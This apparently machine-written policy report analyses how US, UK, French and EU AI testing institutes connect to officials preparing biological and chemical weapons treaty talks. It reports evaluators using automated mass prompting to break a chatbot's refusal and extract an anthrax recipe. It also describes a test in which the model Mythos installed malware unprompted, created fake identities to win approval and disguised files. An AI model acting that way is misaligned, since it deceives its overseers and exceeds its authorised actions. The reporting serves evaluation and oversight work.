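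Kessler and Fall worked in the same department. CAISI was very close on the organisation chart to the people with legal power over the export decision, yet its findings still seem to have had little influence. This is evidence against the view that moving the institute nearer to the decision-makers would be enough to make them listen.

These events are limited evidence about weapons treaties. The immediate danger from Mythos was to computer systems, and large commercial interests were at stake. Officials might pay closer attention to a test that showed a model helping to make a pathogen. The account of CAISI's small role also depends partly on unnamed sources, and influence is difficult to see from outside. But the episode suggests that officials were improvising without a settled procedure for using CAISI's evidence.

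The administration has since tried to create one. It finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. Transformer had reported in July that CAISI would play a "crucial" role in the new standards. Until the White House publishes the framework, outsiders cannot tell what that role is or who will receive the test results.

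### Directors, money and unpublished reports

CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly during this period. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April 2026, and Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, took over. Fall resigned after about three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director in August. He also runs NIST, so he can give CAISI only part of his time. CAISI still had no permanent director in November, the Associated Press reported.

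CAISI's technical staff seem to have been strong despite the turnover of directors. Transformer describes the institute as having some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who previously led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions. Two sources told Transformer for its July article that testing had continued as before.

CAISI has about $15 million to spend in the 2026 financial year. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest is part of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology. The administration has asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, a request it prepared before Mythos appeared. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

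IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its work under the Action Plan properly, and $26 million for a minimal version. It based these figures on the staff, computing power and contracts each task would require, after speaking to people at leading testing organisations. IFP also calculates that CAISI would receive $850 million a year if the United States devoted the same share of government spending to its institute as Britain does. That figure is much less useful, because testing a given model should cost roughly the same in either country, whatever the size of its government.

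IFP's breakdown shows that a shortage of money is likely to hurt CAISI's work with industry and international partners. It puts $10.2 million a year, about a fifth of the costs that it itemises by task, towards distributing findings, shaping international standards and coordinating with industry. The minimal CAISI would run basic evaluations but have limited ability to work with these partners. IFP says that briefings to policymakers are already infrequent and tend to be "high-level and sanitized". An office this small will naturally finish its tests before writing up the results for diplomats, and it may never get to the write-up.

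Published reports would have been an easy substitute for briefings, since an official in any department could read them without belonging to a taskforce or holding a clearance. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, and in August members of Congress began asking for an explanation. CAISI had probably never put its most sensitive biological findings in public reports, so a well-connected American diplomat may not have lost much from the ban. Other countries' delegations lost more, because they have no right to see the private versions.

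### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House body to coordinate federal AI policy. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and has no background in the technology industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

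WBOI's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* lists three other members Trump named: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

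None of the force's six leaders comes from the Commerce Department, CAISI or the State Department, though its staff may well include people from other agencies. It is still surprising that the leaders include the head of the personnel office but nobody from the department that tests the models. The State Department's absence is easier to understand. Trump asked the force to coordinate the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, which is mostly domestic work, and he did not mention foreign governments.

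Clayton explained the force's purpose in terms of competition, telling the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the force's charter also directs it to review how companies and agencies report breaches, hacks and other AI incidents, and to recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing law. The force answers to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Wiles and Bessent had both pressed the Commerce Department over Anthropic's models, so the force gives a formal role to people who were already making the decisions.

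Below that level, the testing agencies have kept working together. On 16 October CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions without instruction and breaks through its operator's controls. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls the document the government's first effort of its kind for AI agents. All three bodies had been part of TRAINS since 2024, and they evidently did not need Biden's memorandum or a seat on the new force to write it together. The document covers how AI agents behave during training and testing, so it is of little use to a delegation that deals with biological or chemical weapons.

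CAISI's place in the hierarchy became less clear in November. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although CAISI remains part of the Commerce Department. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said in a statement that Trump had formally established the force and commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science and technology advisers.

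The force must give the president its own report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and what the government should do about them. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, about seven weeks after the BWC Working Group's last scheduled session ends.

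## How is the UK institute connected to defence, intelligence and policing?

UK AISI works with the security side of government mainly through separate partnerships, each covering one kind of risk. Defence scientists help it with biology and chemistry, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) with cyber-attacks, and the Home Office, the interior ministry, with crime. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), Britain's foreign ministry, takes part in an AI security laboratory that also works with the institute. But when ministers listed AISI's partners in 2025, they did not mention the officials who negotiate weapons treaties.

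### Status, money and staff

On its website, the AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate, a division of a government department. Ministers can therefore rename or move it by announcement, as they did in 2025 and 2026. At the end of November 2026, the website still listed DSIT as the parent department, four months after the government announced that the institute would leave.

AISI now sits in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. According to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, this office also contains the prime minister's staff at No. 10, the core of the Cabinet Office and a new AI Taskforce, which directs the government's AI strategy. Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary, leads the office (Markson, 2026, *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*). Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*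 (2026) names Ollie Ilott as head of the taskforce. He also directed the 2023 taskforce from which AISI grew. AISI's managers therefore already know some of the people closest to the prime minister, and work in the same office as them.

Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, said that a reorganisation like this takes twelve months, "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models", according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. He wanted an assurance that AISI would not lose momentum.

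In September 2026 the chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting, and had then offered a date when members were away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The delay matters because select committees are one of the few ways for outsiders to learn who receives AISI's findings.

The usual figure for AISI's annual budget, about £66 million, comes from the press. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, gives that figure and also reports a £240 million government grant in 2025, which would last a little over three and a half years at that rate. In October 2026 the Treasury announced another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The new annual budget is unclear because the Treasury did not state how many years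 the money was for. The prime minister's office has also mentioned £500 million for "testing frontier AI", but that sum includes cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

A May 2026 New York Times report, republished by The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, put AISI's staff at roughly 100. This is probably too low, because by June AISI claimed more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams.

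### Biology and chemistry

AISI's partner on dual-use science is the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that AISI's experts "collaborate closely" with Dstl to assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of advanced AI. This partnership matters most for the biological and chemical weapons treaties, and the government has published the least about it. AISI withholds its work on dual-use science, so outsiders cannot tell whether Dstl writes test questions, marks answers, does laboratory work or only advises.

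The New York Times report suggests why AISI would want such a partner. Four AISI experts were trying to get a chatbot to give them instructions for making anthrax. It refused at first, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment with a step-by-step recipe. A skilled computer scientist can defeat a safeguard like this without knowing much about anthrax, but only a specialist could judge the recipe.

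AISI depends on Dstl for only some of this knowledge. The same report describes AISI's staff as a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers. These specialists would still benefit from what the Ministry of Defence knows about particular weapons and the people trying to get them.

In October 2026 the government announced another technical body, an AI Biosecurity Lab that will use AI to detect and monitor biological threats. The lab is to receive £100 million of the £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative, and the rest is for better surveillance and for medical countermeasures against priority pathogens. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. AISI tests models from both companies, so the government will be accepting a large gift from firms whose products it assesses, although the gift is for a different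 body.

This lab will study defence against biological threats, while AISI measures how much AI models add to them. A delegation to the BWC could use advice on both subjects. How the lab, AISI and Dstl divide the work will affect whom the delegation should ask.

### Cyber-attacks

AISI has described its cyber partnership in much more detail. It works with the NCSC, the national technical authority for cyber security, and the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) to identify ways AI could help cause significant harm, such as an attack on essential infrastructure. Its researchers then work out which skills a model would need for each scenario, and how much expertise an attacker would need to get the model to use them.

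They test for the skills with more than 80 automated evaluations and with expert probing, in which cyber and AI specialists work together to see how far they can push a model. Automated tests are quick enough to run before a release but often miss the most a model can do. Expert probing better imitates a sophisticated attacker. The NCSC's knowledge of attackers helps determine what AISI tests, and AISI also looks for ways to translate its scores into real-world risk so that officials who don't build AI models can use them in risk assessments.

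Some of the results are useful to defenders even without the secret details. In 2026 AISI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. It found that the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Nobody can recall an open model, whereas a company can withdraw a closed one or block a customer, so the NCSC can take the gap as a rough estimate of how long defenders have before attackers can use a new capability freely.

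AISI's tests of Anthropic's Mythos attracted the most attention. The institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to get the model for safety testing, according to the New York Times. It published findings six days after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports that in a later test, the model tried to install malicious software without being told to, created fake identities to persuade people to approve its actions and rewrote files to make them look harmless. The researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour. AISI said this was the first time it had seen autonomy and deception emerge so clearly without explicit prompting.

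### Crime

AISI's criminal misuse team works with the Home Office. It develops threat models with police and national-security partners. These are plausible accounts of how criminals might use advanced AI to harm people in Britain. The team then looks for cases where an AI model would help criminals significantly more than the internet or the dark web would.

One of its tests measures how readily models comply with criminal requests. AISI and its government partners wrote a set of questions, some openly harmful and others with innocent uses too. One harmful question was how to embezzle money from a company without alerting the auditors. They reworded and repeated the questions to make a much larger set, put them to a range of models, and had another AI model grade each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal.

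AISI acknowledges that this test covered only text, allowed one question at a time and measured whether a model complied rather than whether its answer would help a criminal. The team plans to address the last limitation with uplift studies like those in biology.

The team also plans to share its results with government partners, partly so that the police can decide where to put resources. The Home Office helps to choose the threats, AISI measures them, and officials know in advance which decision the results are meant to inform. A foreign ministry preparing for a treaty meeting could ask for the same arrangement.

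### The people who connect AISI to Downing Street and GCHQ

Personal ties have probably mattered as much as formal partnerships. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The New York Times reported that other staff came from the intelligence agencies, and AISI says its policy, operations and strategy teams include people from No. 10 and the national-security community.

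Such ties have practical advantages. Someone who has worked at GCHQ knows whom to call there and what will persuade its analysts. An adviser who sees the prime minister regularly can explain a test result and its uncertainties in person, before the result has passed through several summaries.

But some of these people have since left their posts. By early September 2026 Henry de Zoete was director. Leung gave up both her full-time jobs at the end of that month because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She still has ties to both institutions as AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and she also has a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. The government said it would appoint a new prime ministerial adviser on AI, but did not say whether this person would also work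 for AISI.

### Does AISI have more influence than CAISI?

Transformer argued in July 2026 that AISI appeared to have more influence across the UK government than CAISI had in Washington. It cited AISI's work with the NCSC, its contributions to regulation, and the positions that Leung and Beaumont then held. It also reported that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

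These ratios are about right. At the exchange rate the New York Times used, £66 million is roughly $88 million, just under six times CAISI's $15 million this year. AISI also spends nearly twice as much per employee, although some of its money goes on grants to outside researchers. Spending on computing matters for this kind of work. AISI warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

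OpenAI, in its published account of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic, in its account of Mythos and Fable, each credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is evidence that AISI tests well and has good relations with companies, but not that it influences ministers. CAISI also had capable staff and access to models, yet officials made little use of its work.

Better evidence became available on 30 November 2026, in a letter de Zoete and his fellow director had written to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham read this conclusion to a parliamentary committee, according to The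 Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He also asked AISI to publish the letter.

On the same day, the prime minister announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Washington, by contrast, has banned the publication of CAISI's assessments. AISI kept its access to the prime minister after Leung and Beaumont had left the posts that Transformer cited.

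Still, Burnham had his own reasons to act. A cyber-attack had forced the work and pensions department's services offline the week before, and he said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend. AISI's letter may have changed his mind or given him authority for something he already wanted to do.

His decision was also easier than the one the Trump administration faced over export controls on Mythos, because a new committee and a diplomatic initiative cost much less and have fewer opponents. Nobody knows whether AISI would prevail in London if its findings threatened a large British company.

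AISI's influence also does not extend beyond the UK. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the Lords in June that very few organisations besides AISI had received Mythos and Fable before their release. By September that access was in doubt. AISI disclosed that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, and press reports claimed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete.

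In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). But he said that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A British diplomat who wanted to cite AISI's results would therefore face the risk that the institute could not test the next model.

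Transformer was probably right that AISI has more influence over its government than CAISI has over its own. AISI has steadier leadership, more money and a prime minister who quotes it in public. But the evidence of its influence is strongest on cyber-attacks and the control of advanced AI, and there is little evidence on biological and chemical weapons.

### Is there a link to arms-control officials?

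In February 2025, Kyle told Parliament that the institute's partners were Dstl, LASR, the NCSC, the Home Office and "the national security community". He gave much the same list in his letter to the science committee, adding "wider government". He did not name the FCDO in either. A year later, an MP or peer asked whether the government's modelling of frontier AI risks was adequate. Narayan replied that AISI works with the "national security community and government experts" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*), which may or may not include arms-control officials.

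LASR is the only AISI partner with a stated FCDO role. The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)* lists the FCDO among the organisations that provide its experts, along with DSIT, the intelligence agencies, Oxford University and others. The government launched LASR in November 2024 as a partnership between public bodies, universities and companies, with the aims of making the country more resilient to cyber-attacks and helping the economy grow.

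People from the foreign ministry and people who work with AISI therefore already take part in the same organisation, LASR. But they meet there to discuss the security of AI, and an FCDO cyber specialist may have no contact with the colleagues who prepare for the BWC. The Alan Turing Institute's description does not mention arms control. The FCDO's name on the list is not enough reason to treat LASR as a route for biological test results.

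The weapons inspectors on AISI's staff may be a better connection to arms-control delegations. They are likely to know how treaty bodies work and what evidence diplomats can use, and some may still have friends in the delegations. But personal contacts can't replace a procedure for sharing findings, particularly when the findings are secret.

AISI could still be in regular contact with the FCDO's arms-control officials. Governments do not announce every working arrangement, and a document on biological security might well describe contacts that an AI minister would leave out. Dstl could also pass findings on to those officials, since it works with AISI and belongs to a ministry with its own interest in the treaties. The public descriptions of AISI's partnerships do not establish that either happens.

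AISI has a growing role in diplomacy outside the weapons treaties. Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries, and AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027, covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and keeping AI "out of the hands of bad actors". The last of these overlaps with the subject of the weapons treaties, but the prime minister's office is leading the work and the G20 will negotiate it, separately from the BWC and the OPCW.

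## Where do other countries place their institutes?

France has put its AI testers closer to its arms-control experts than Britain or the United States has. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN) helps run the French institute, INESIA, and has staff who work on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). AI testing and arms control are further apart in the European Union, where the European Commission runs the AI Office and diplomats speak for the EU on disarmament.

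| Testing body | Where it sits | Security bodies involved | Lead on weapons treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Members of the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes | State Department |
| UK AISI | Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, after a move from DSIT | Dstl, the NCSC and the Home Office, through separate partnerships | FCDO |
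| INESIA (France) | Shared by the SGDSN and the economy ministry | The SGDSN, which helps to run it, and the national cyber-security agency | Foreign ministry, with help from the SGDSN |
| AI Office (EU) | European Commission | None named when it joined the institutes' international network | EU diplomats, alongside those of the member states |

No foreign ministry runs any of these four institutes. But science and commerce ministries don't always run them either, since the French and British prime ministers' offices are now involved in their countries' institutes.

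The institutes formed an international network in November 2024, and its records give some evidence of where other governments place them. Canada's industry ministry published the network's founding mission statement. Australia funded research for the network through CSIRO, its national science agency, and South Korea did so through its own institute's programme, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*. This suggests that the institutes may sit in civilian parts of government, but a ministry can publish a statement or pay for research without running an institute. Singapore's institute helped to lead the first joint test, and Japan and Kenya were founding members. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) lists all these members by country and does not name their ministries. India and China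 have AI safety bodies but do not belong to the network.

Membership in the network is also poor evidence that a country has a working institute. France signed the mission statement on 21 November 2024, ten weeks before it had an institute. TIME described the founders as institutes from nine nations and the European Commission, but the founders more carefully called themselves "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices".

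### INESIA's four members

The French government inaugurated INESIA, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, on 31 January 2025, just before an international AI summit in Paris. It did not create a new legal entity. According to Campus France, the agency that promotes French higher education abroad, INESIA's mission is to bring together national bodies that already existed. There are four of them:

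- ANSSI, the national cyber-security agency
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science
- LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory
- PEReN, a government unit that specialises in digital regulation

INESIA is therefore partly a shared name and management for other organisations' staff. One of these organisations, LNE, has worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations of robots and of systems that process language or images (LNE, 2025).

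However, none of INESIA's four members is a biological or chemical weapons laboratory, so it would have to seek that expertise elsewhere, probably from the French defence ministry. France's testers may be able to reach its arms-control experts easily but have few findings on biology or chemistry to share with them so far.

Two bodies lead France's INESIA. The SGDSN is responsible for national security, and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate is responsible for business. According to LNE, INESIA aims both to protect national security and to build the public trust that LNE considers fundamental to the widespread adoption of AI. Commerce and DSIT had the same mixture of motives, but in France a security body has an equal share in running the institute.

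### What the secretariat does in arms control

The SGDSN exists because defence concerns every ministry. Its secretary-general assists the prime minister on defence and national security, according to an SGDSN presentation on export controls, and much of the work is getting other ministries to agree.

The SGDSN's directorate for international, strategic and technological affairs deals with the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and helps to prepare international negotiations that affect French security. According to a job description from March 2021, *Fiche de poste* (2021), the secretariat wanted a deputy for its biology officer, with a master's degree in biology, biotechnology or a related field. Some professional experience would be "a plus".

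The person hired as deputy would follow preparations for the BWC's annual meeting, attend it, and suggest ideas for the meetings of experts. The deputy would also give technical advice on export licences, help judge which French research units might attract foreign spies, and monitor emerging technologies and dual-use biology. Other duties included occasionally preparing the directorate's weekly summary on proliferation and running the secretariat of the national advisory council on biosecurity, which met its American counterpart once a year.

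This is close to the job a government would need to create to get AI findings to a delegation. The deputy has the training to understand a biological test, already follows new technology, and goes to Geneva. But the description predates INESIA by almost four years. The SGDSN had a suitable person to receive test results then, but nobody has announced that this person receives them.

INESIA's most obvious connection to the SGDSN is through ANSSI, which is part of the secretariat. According to the SGDSN's *Rapport d'activité 2024*, ANSSI had 696 staff at the end of 2024, while the directorate that handles weapons proliferation had 63. A cyber specialist at ANSSI who works on INESIA's tests has the same ultimate boss as the biology officer, but might never meet them.

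The SGDSN's work on export controls gives it a second use for test results. It coordinates France's technical position in four groups of supplier countries that agree which sensitive goods to control. One of them, the Australia Group, covers materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons, and added four items to its lists in 2024. If a test found that an AI model could guide a beginner through one difficult stage of producing a toxin, governments would have a reason to look harder at who buys the equipment for the next stage. They could do this without the consent of all the parties to the BWC, so for some findings a supplier group may be a more practical destination than the BWC meetings in Geneva.

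The secretariat also brings the relevant ministries together every month. It chairs the commission that examines arms exports, which includes the foreign, defence and economy ministries. Since June 2023 it has also chaired a similar commission for goods with both civilian and military uses, whose system handled almost 3,000 applications for individual licences in 2024. The White House created a new committee over Mythos, but French officials would not need a new one to discuss an AI finding.

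The directorate's head, Agnès Romatet-Espagne, said in the secretariat's 2024 report that technologies such as generative AI raise questions because they could help weapons spread. She said her staff followed them closely, with the aim of regulating them without slowing their development.

### Does the link show in French positions?

The foreign ministry still leads on the treaties through its directorate for strategic affairs, security and disarmament. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu* lists the directorate's deputy director, Catherine Calothy, as a participant in a parliamentary round table on arms control. Assemblée nationale records from the 2018–19 session name Nicolas Roche as the directorate's head. A Nicolas Roche, almost certainly the same man, has run the SGDSN since March 2025. If so, the official whose secretariat helps to run INESIA used to head the foreign ministry's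 disarmament directorate.

French diplomats also have some influence over the BWC talks. UNODA's *Septième session du Groupe de travail sur le renforcement de la Convention* (2025) lists a French ambassador, Anne Lazar-Sury, as one of the Working Group's two vice-chairs. France also holds the 2026 presidency of the G7 Global Partnership (2026), which funds work against weapons of mass destruction, and opened its term by warning that fast-moving technology was changing the risks.

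France's statements at these meetings are consistent with good technical advice, but most of them have other explanations. In December 2023, France told the BWC's parties that they could finish work on a mechanism for following science and technology within a year if they moved faster (France 2023). INESIA did not exist then, so it cannot be the reason for France's interest in scientific advice. The interest in evidence is older still. France did not join the convention until 1984 because it objected to the lack of means of verification, according to the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *The fight against biological weapons*.

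French statements to the OPCW are more useful here, because France made them after INESIA opened. France (2025) argued in July that science must establish the risks of AI objectively so that governments can anticipate them, and that this requires reliable technical tools. It referred to national and international efforts to make AI safe and secure, which presumably include INESIA's. An AI evaluator could have written much of that passage, but for the analysis of chemical risks France looked to a working group that the OPCW's scientific advisers had set up in January 2025.

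By March 2026 France had told the OPCW that emerging technologies could profoundly affect its work. France's *Point 8 de l’ordre du jour* (2026) welcomes conferences on the subject in Berlin and Rabat and says the Paris summit was organised in the same spirit. A diplomat could say all this after reading a summary of the summit, so a reference to what a particular model could do, or how much it helped a novice chemist, would be much stronger evidence of a working link with INESIA.

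France's public positions are weak evidence for or against treating it as an exception. If the SGDSN used a secret test result to decide which wording France should support, the delegation might never mention the test, and its statements could look the same as they would have without it. The case for an exception therefore depends mainly on France's organisation.

### Two kinds of European representative

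The European Commission, the EU's executive body, represents the EU on AI testing. The network's mission statement names the Commission among the founders, and later documents list the member as the European Union. On weapons treaties, the EU speaks through its diplomats and acts through the Council, where member states' governments meet.

In November 2024, an EU representative delivered the *EU General Statement* (2024) to the UN disarmament committee, about a resolution to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. The statement was on behalf of the EU and its member states, and five candidate countries aligned themselves with it. A finding included in such a statement would have the support of 32 governments, more than a British or American statement could have by itself.

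It would be hard for the European Commission to bring a test finding to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The Commission would first have to give the finding to the EU's diplomats, who speak for 27 governments and would have trouble citing a test that one of those governments doubted or had not been allowed to see. Each member state is also a party to the BWC and sends its own delegation, while the EU is not a party. The EU pays for some of the convention's work, but that money goes through the Council too. In March 2025 the French government sent its parliament a draft Council decision, *Décision du Conseil visant à soutenir la convention sur les armes biologiques* (Assemblée nationale, 2025), to support the current talks and preparations for the next review conference.

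France can avoid some of these difficulties. It is the only EU country with its own seat in the network of institutes, so the other 26 depend on the Commission for information from it. In The Hague, France can usually speak both through the EU's statement and for itself. In March 2026, for example, its delegation endorsed the EU's statement on emerging technologies and then added points of its own. If INESIA had a useful finding that other Europeans were reluctant to include in the EU's statement, France could add it to its own remarks.

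### The international network of institutes

The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, and the American institute became the network's first chair. The State Department therefore had a visible role in the institutes' international work, although Biden's October 2024 memorandum had given it no role in testing AI models. USAID, the American foreign-aid agency, promised $3.8 million for AI safety research in the countries where it worked.

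The heads of the institutes and offices represent their governments in the network. Their mission statement describes them as technical organisations and sets four priorities: research, testing, shared ways to interpret tests, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. Members may share results from their own evaluations "as appropriate", a loose phrase that Biden also used for sending findings to other American agencies. It lets each institute withhold its most sensitive results from other members.

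Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested the model's general academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and its tendency to make things up when answering from a limited set of information. None of the test concerned weapons. Its purpose was to learn how to test together. The experts found that small differences in method, or in the techniques used to get the best performance from a model, could affect the results.

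If two institutes test the same model for biological risks with slightly different instructions, one may report a danger that the other misses. Delegations could arrive at treaty meetings with contradictory figures, and a state that wanted to block a text could point to the disagreement. Common testing methods would make this less likely, even if the institutes never ran a weapons test together.

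The network's other early projects were not closely related to arms control either. Governments and charities promised more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as fake images used for fraud or sexual abuse. Members agreed that risk assessments should have six qualities, including being transparent and reproducible. These standards make sense for most AI research, but secret tests for weapons risks could hardly meet them.

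On the day the network met, the American institute also announced the TRAINS Taskforce. The United States kept its domestic work on weapons in a separate organisation from its international work on languages and hallucinations.

In December 2025 the members met again in San Diego, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. They renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" as the British and American institutes had done earlier that year. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said the new name reflected the network's changing priorities, and announced that Britain would become its coordinator.

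The British and American governments have since described the network differently. Narayan, the British AI minister, said its mission was to make trust "the foundation of progress". NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) emphasises that CAISI founded the network, hosted the San Diego meeting and had already been working on many of the points members agreed on, but doesn't mention Britain's new role.

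Since then the members have worked mostly on methods. They published a list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026, and finished their first full guide in July, when they met in Seoul alongside another research conference. The guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), is for independent evaluators who run automated tests of language models. It covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, get the best performance from a model and keep proper records. The members plan to work on AI agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

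Canada's institute argued in a paper that evaluators should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and methods, but should withhold details such as chemical, biological or nuclear datasets and ways of breaking a model's safeguards. A diplomat could then learn why an institute ran a test and how far to trust it, without receiving a list of dangerous questions. This seems a reasonable model for a treaty briefing. The withheld details would matter mainly to a government that wanted to dispute the result.

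INESIA's paper advised evaluators who are short of time, money or computing power to begin by asking which decision a test will inform, who will make it, and what result would change it. It then advised them to run light tests and go deeper only where they find a signal. For the BWC, this would mean consulting the delegation before designing the test, much as AISI's crime team works with the Home Office.

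### Is the network a second diplomatic channel?

Governments certainly pursue their interests in the network. NIST says CAISI takes part to promote technical practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. Diplomats do similar work. The members also issue joint statements, choose who will coordinate them and meet around international summits. In February 2026 they continued their talks at a summit in India, which is not a member.

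The State Department seems to have become less prominent in this work. It was a joint host in 2024, but NIST's 2026 account mentions only the commerce secretary's instructions and the Action Plan. State may still advise CAISI privately, but public evidence suggests that a technology agency in the Commerce Department now represents the United States on how to measure AI, while other members send their own institutes or offices.

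The network is a very limited alternative to the weapons treaties. Its members discuss how to test models and cannot bind their governments. Its ten members include the EU, but most of the BWC's 187 parties, including Russia, China and India, are not represented. Brazil, France and Georgia provide the Working Group's chair and vice-chairs, and only France is in the network.

The institutes could more plausibly play a narrower role. They trust one another enough to run tests together, and their mission statement allows them to exchange results privately. One institute could therefore warn another about a biological finding long before either government was ready to raise it in Geneva. The second country's arrangements would determine whether the warning reached its delegation. Because INESIA belongs to the network and the SGDSN helps run INESIA, a British finding could in principle reach French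 arms-control officials before it reached British ones.

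## Who writes the briefs that delegations take to weapons treaty meetings?

Arms-control officials in the State Department and the FCDO appear to take the lead in preparing their countries' delegations to the BWC, with help from defence officials and scientific advisers. The AI institutes don't seem to take part directly. The published participant lists for two BWC meetings in 2025 include nobody from CAISI, AISI, the Commerce Department or DSIT. France's delegation that August did include an official from the SGDSN, which had been helping to run INESIA since January.

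An official can write a test finding into the delegation's brief, and a diplomat can read it out in Geneva months later without ever meeting the people who ran the test. But the official first has to know about the finding, and then persuade several other offices to let the delegation use it.

### What a brief has to settle

Much of a brief is about individual words. In August 2026 the BWC Working Group argued over a sentence on the Tianjin biosecurity guidelines. The United States wanted to delete it, and Iran wanted the group to "take note" of the guidelines instead of "acknowledging" them. China pointed out that an earlier text had used "endorse", and would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge", according to CBW Events. The Chinese delegate had evidently arrived knowing which word China preferred and the weakest one it would accept.

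Delegates need such instructions in advance because the text changes quickly. The Chair issued a 31-page draft on 6 August, eleven days before the session opened. He then produced five more versions during the five-day session, according to the catalogue in CBW Events' *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group*. If a delegate asks the capital about a phrase one evening, the wording may have changed by the time the answer arrives the next day.

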